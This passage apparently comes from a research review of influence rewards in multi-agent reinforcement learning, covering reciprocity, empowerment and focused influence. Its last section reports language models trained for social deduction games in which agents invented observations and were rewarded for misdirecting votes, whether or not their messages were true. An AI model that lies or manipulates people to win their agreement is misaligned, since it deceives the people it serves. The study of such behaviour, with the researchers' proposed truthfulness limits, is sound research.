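For example, suppose a door opens only while agent 1 stands on a switch, and agent 1 is on the switch 10% of the times that agent 2 tries the door. If agent 2 gets through, EITI gives agent 1 a reward of $\ln(1/0.1) \approx 2.3$, whatever is on the other side. Leaving out discounting and the bonus for unfamiliar states, EDTI gives it $0.9 \times V_2$, where $V_2$ is the value to agent 2 of reaching the room beyond. That reward is 9 if $V_2$ is 10, zero if the room is worthless, and −9 if the room is a trap with a value of −10.

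This difference mattered in a maze with three doors, only one of which led to a reward. After 7,400 training updates, EITI still encouraged agents to open all three doors about equally, while EDTI by then favoured the useful door and its agents performed better. In a simpler maze with no useless doors, EITI had the advantage because EDTI first had to learn which situations were valuable. The original social influence reward, combined with a curiosity bonus, did not solve the simpler maze within 9,000 updates.

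In another task, two agents had to push a heavy box to a wall, which required them to push in the same direction at the same time. EITI and EDTI did much better than the other methods, which earned little or no reward. Both methods also helped agents learn to attack a dangerous animal together for a reward of 300, instead of separately collecting treasures worth 10 each.

These agents shared a reward, so anything that helped the team benefited them all. If their interests conflicted, EDTI's weighting would still favour helping a partner, but a selfish partner could exploit an agent that kept helping it.

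### Focusing influence on neglected parts of the state

Agents can also waste their influence by spreading it too thinly. Park, Lee and Han (2025), in *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, developed a reward (FIM) that encourages a team to keep changing the same part of the state. For each state variable $d$, such as the position of a box, a learned model estimates

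$$\mathrm{Inf}^d = \sum_i \Big(|\Delta^d(\mathbf a)| - \mathbb{E}_{\tilde a_i}\big[|\Delta^d(\tilde a_i, \mathbf a_{-i})|\big]\Big),$$

where $\Delta^d$ is the change in the variable, $\mathbf a_{-i}$ is the other agents' actions and $\tilde a_i$ is a random action for agent $i$.

Suppose a box moves one square if two agents push it together and otherwise stays put. A random action is the right push one time in five. If both agents push, $\mathrm{Inf} = 2 \times (1 - 0.2) = 1.6$. If one agent pushes while the other stands still, $\mathrm{Inf} = -0.2$, because a random action by the idle agent would have moved the box one time in five.

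A running total, $e_t^d = \gamma e_{t-1}^d + \mathrm{Inf}_t^d$, records recent influence on each variable. The reward is

$$r_t = \sum_d w_d\, \mathrm{Inf}_t^d \max(e_{t-1}^d, 1),$$

where the weights $w_d$ are larger for variables whose changes have been less varied. Without discounting or weights, the first joint push earns 1.6 and the fourth in a row earns $1.6 \times 4.8 = 7.7$.

Park and colleagues tested FIM in a room with two heavy boxes, where the agents had to choose the same box and keep pushing it until it reached a wall. The full method succeeded, but versions without the running total or without the weights failed, as did LAIES, an earlier method that rewarded influence on the same variables. FIM also had the best overall success rates in StarCraft and football tasks that rewarded only the final result. The researchers tuned FIM but ran the competing methods with their authors'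 code, so the comparison may favour FIM.

In the StarCraft battle 3s_vs_5z, the weights favoured the enemies' health, and the agents learned to concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time. So the same kind of reward that helps a team push a box can also help it defeat an opponent. FIM measures the size of a change, not whether the change benefits those it affects. It relies on the shared team reward to make the influence useful, so these experiments don't test how it would work in a social dilemma.

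### Repaying help and harm

In a social dilemma, others can free-ride on an agent that always raises their returns. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, adapted Wang and colleagues' measure to make help conditional. Their agents, called Reciprocators, learn to repay both help and harm.

The *value influence* of agent $i$ on agent $j$ is the difference between $j$'s expected return after $i$'s action and its expected return averaged over $i$'s possible actions:

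$$VI_{i \to j} = Q_j(s, \mathbf a) - \sum_{\tilde a_i}\pi_i(\tilde a_i)\,Q_j(s, \tilde a_i, \mathbf a_{-i}).$$

A Reciprocator keeps a balance of how much more its partner has helped it than it has helped its partner:

$$B_t = B_{t-1} + VI_{\text{partner} \to \text{self}} - VI_{\text{self} \to \text{partner}}.$$

It then receives the extra reward $B_{t-1} \times VI_{\text{self} \to \text{partner}}$. The table shows how this works when an action changes the partner's expected return by 1.

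| Balance so far | Reward for helping | Reward for harming |
|---|---:|---:|
| +2 (partner has helped more) | +2 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 (partner has harmed more) | −2 | +2 |

Opening the gate and blocking the path now earn opposite rewards unless the balance is zero. The partner then learns to cooperate out of self-interest, because helpful actions tend to lead to better returns than harmful ones. But at a balance of zero, the extra reward gives a Reciprocator no reason to make the first helpful move.

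Zhou and colleagues tested this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. One opponent was model-free opponent shaping (MFOS), which learns to steer other learners by observing many of their training runs. The table gives average rewards.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
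|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary learner | Ordinary learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| Reciprocator | Ordinary learner | −1.03 | −1.06 |
| Reciprocator | Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.06 |
| MFOS | Ordinary learner | −0.65 | −1.88 |
| MFOS | Reciprocator | −0.98 | −1.06 |

MFOS and the Reciprocator both influenced the ordinary learner's behaviour, but the Reciprocator led it to near-complete cooperation while MFOS exploited it. Skill at influencing a partner can therefore lead to cooperation or exploitation, depending on the agent's objective.

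In Coins, where picking up a coin of the partner's colour reduces the partner's reward by 2, a Reciprocator led an ordinary learner to prefer coins of the learner's own colour. This took 32,000 steps, compared with 512,000 for MFOS. Two Reciprocators playing together each earned a reward of about 8 per 32 steps. The extra reward shrank to a negligible share of their total reward, so it had not simply replaced the game's incentives.

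Cooperation was less stable when Zhou and colleagues trained a Reciprocator from sampled episodes of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Value influence compares each action with the partner's usual behaviour, so a partner that cooperated predictably received less and less credit. The Reciprocator then began to exploit the partner, the partner defected more often, and the extra reward led the Reciprocator to cooperate more again. This cycle repeated during training.

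Reciprocators also need more information than influence agents. In these experiments, every agent saw the full state and everyone's actions and rewards.

### Learning reciprocity by imitation

*Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier method that doesn't need the partner's rewards. Selfish agents, called innovators, train alongside imitators that learn to be as helpful or harmful as the innovator.

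An imitator learns to predict its own future reward from the innovator's state and action. The *niceness* of an action is the amount by which it raises that prediction. The imitator adds up recent niceness, with older actions fading, and receives the extra reward

$$-(N_{\text{imitator}} - N_{\text{innovator}})^2.$$

The imitator rates its own actions by applying the same network to itself, as if it were in the innovator's place. This requires both agents to have the same actions and payoffs. If the innovator's niceness is −2 and the imitator's is 0, the imitator receives a reward of −4 before scaling, and it can shrink this penalty by being less nice. The innovator then learns that selfish behaviour leads to worse treatment.

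A group of one innovator and four imitators earned more than selfish agents in both Cleanup and Harvest. In a typical Cleanup episode, the innovator occasionally went to clean the river and several imitators joined it. In Coins, the niceness network gave picking up a coin of the wrong colour an average score of −0.35 and other actions scores close to zero, so it had learned which actions did harm. Agents still cooperated less fully than with an earlier planning method, whose clearer retaliation may be easier to learn from.

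Two further tests in Cleanup suggest that reciprocity caused the improvement. Imitators that only copied the innovator's actions, without matching its niceness, did no better than selfish agents. When Eccles and colleagues replaced the imitators with copies of the trained innovator and continued training, cleaning and collective return soon fell.

The researchers also estimated how strongly each agent influenced another, using a network that predicted the agents' actions. The innovator's influence on its imitators was 0.97 when the imitators matched a hand-written measure of cleaning, and 0.35 when they used learned niceness. Between selfish agents, it was 0.27. Yet the two kinds of imitator achieved similar returns in Cleanup. The influence scores may not be fully comparable because they come from separately trained networks, but the results give little reason to think that more influence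 means more cooperation.

### Empowering oneself or a partner

Shah and colleagues object that an agent receives the social influence reward for affecting others whether or not this benefits anyone. In their framework, designers instead choose whose control over the future an agent should increase.

Their two connected agents were pendulums joined at the tips by an elastic tendon, and each could apply a limited turning force to itself. When both pursued their own empowerment, a much stronger agent usually swung upright and held the weaker one down. Agents of similar strength could swing upright together, but each then had less empowerment than a dominant agent had, so the stronger agent had no selfish reason to prefer equality.

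When the right-hand agent maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment instead, the left-hand agent could swing upright over a much wider range of strengths, sometimes with forces too weak for it to do so alone.

The choice of whom to empower also mattered in a simulated flock, where agents tend to align with their neighbours. When 125 agents each maximised their own empowerment, they split into two streams moving in opposite directions. When 99 of 100 agents maximised the empowerment of a single leader, they aligned with one another and the leader moved against them, gaining freedom of movement at their expense.

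These agents had no task and earned no environmental reward, so the experiments can't show whether empowering others raises collective return. Giving one agent more options can also give it more ways to harm a third agent.

### Language models that persuade each other

In social deduction games, a small group with hidden identities tries to mislead a larger group, which has to identify them through discussion. Influence is clearly distinct from cooperation in these games, because the same persuasive skill can help either side.

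Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a text version of the game Among Us. Crewmates complete tasks while one imposter tries to kill them. When a crewmate reports a body, the players discuss who is responsible and vote to eject a suspect. Between messages, the program asks each crewmate whom it would vote for and adds up the probabilities they give to the true imposter. A crewmate's speaking reward is

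$$r_t = B_t - B_{t'},$$

where $B_{t'}$ is this sum before its message and $B_t$ the sum afterwards. If a message raises three crewmates' probabilities from 0.3 to 0.5, the speaker earns 0.6. The imposter receives the opposite reward. To make listeners more reliable, the researchers also trained crewmates to identify the imposter from what they had seen and heard.

The full method doubled the win rate of ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of this gain came from the training in listening rather than the speaking reward. Models trained only to listen already tended to share their suspicions. Fully trained crewmates won 51–56% of games against imposters that kept adapting to them.

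The speaking reward is calculated using the imposter's true identity, so it favours correct conclusions over wrong ones, whether the evidence for them is real or invented. Crewmates sometimes made up observations to persuade others to vote for the true imposter, and these lies earned the same reward as honest testimony with the same effect. Sarkar and colleagues consider this potentially dangerous outside the game and recommend training for truthfulness.

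Coordination could also make discussion pointless. When all the crewmates learned together, some teams settled on staying silent and voting out anyone who spoke. This worked almost perfectly until the imposter adapted. The researchers prevented such conventions by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed.

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, rewarded changes in public behaviour as well as accurate beliefs. In One Night Werewolf, they trained a player called the Minion, which knows who the Werewolf is and wins if the Werewolf survives. The Minion chose an innocent player and earned reward when others voted for that player instead of the Werewolf. The share of votes for its target rose in all five models tested, by 2.1% to 28.7%. Because the reward was for misdirecting other players, the Minion gained influence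 at the other side's expense.

In the game Avalon, players vote on whether to approve a team for a mission. The researchers had the other players vote before and after the trained model spoke, which let them measure the effect of its message in a single situation. After training, the model moved more group decisions in the intended direction, with gains of 10.6–21.3%. The reward depended on how the votes changed, regardless of whether the message was true.

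They also tested what happens when agents try to influence others without first working out the situation. Models played the honest side in Werewolf without further training, and were instructed to infer hidden roles, influence other players, or do both. The table gives their win rates in percent.

| Model | Neither | Infer roles | Influence others | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24 | 32 | 33 | 37 |
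| Qwen2.5-14B | 15 | 16 | 17 | 23 |
| Qwen3-4B | 21 | 30 | 12 | 34 |
| GLM-4-9B | 19 | 21 | 21.5 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14 | 18 | 16 | 19 |

Instructing Qwen3-4B to influence others without also instructing it to infer roles nearly halved its win rate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that persuasion can amplify mistaken suspicions. Instructions to do both helped every model, though some gains were small.

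The researchers then trained all the players on one side together, rewarding them for identifying roles and for moving votes towards useful targets. The win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, and from near zero to 65–75% in Avalon, although winning was not the main training reward. In nine-player Werewolf, the trained honest side won 72–96% of games against nine opposing models.

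The combined reward ties persuasion to an accurate view of who is on which side, but it doesn't require honest arguments. Zhang and colleagues warn that a reward for persuasion may increase influence without making beliefs more truthful, and suggest limits based on truthfulness, consent and disclosure of uncertainty. In a simulated game, designers could check a player's claims about what it saw against the program's record, and reduce its reward for false claims. Neither group of researchers tested such a penalty.
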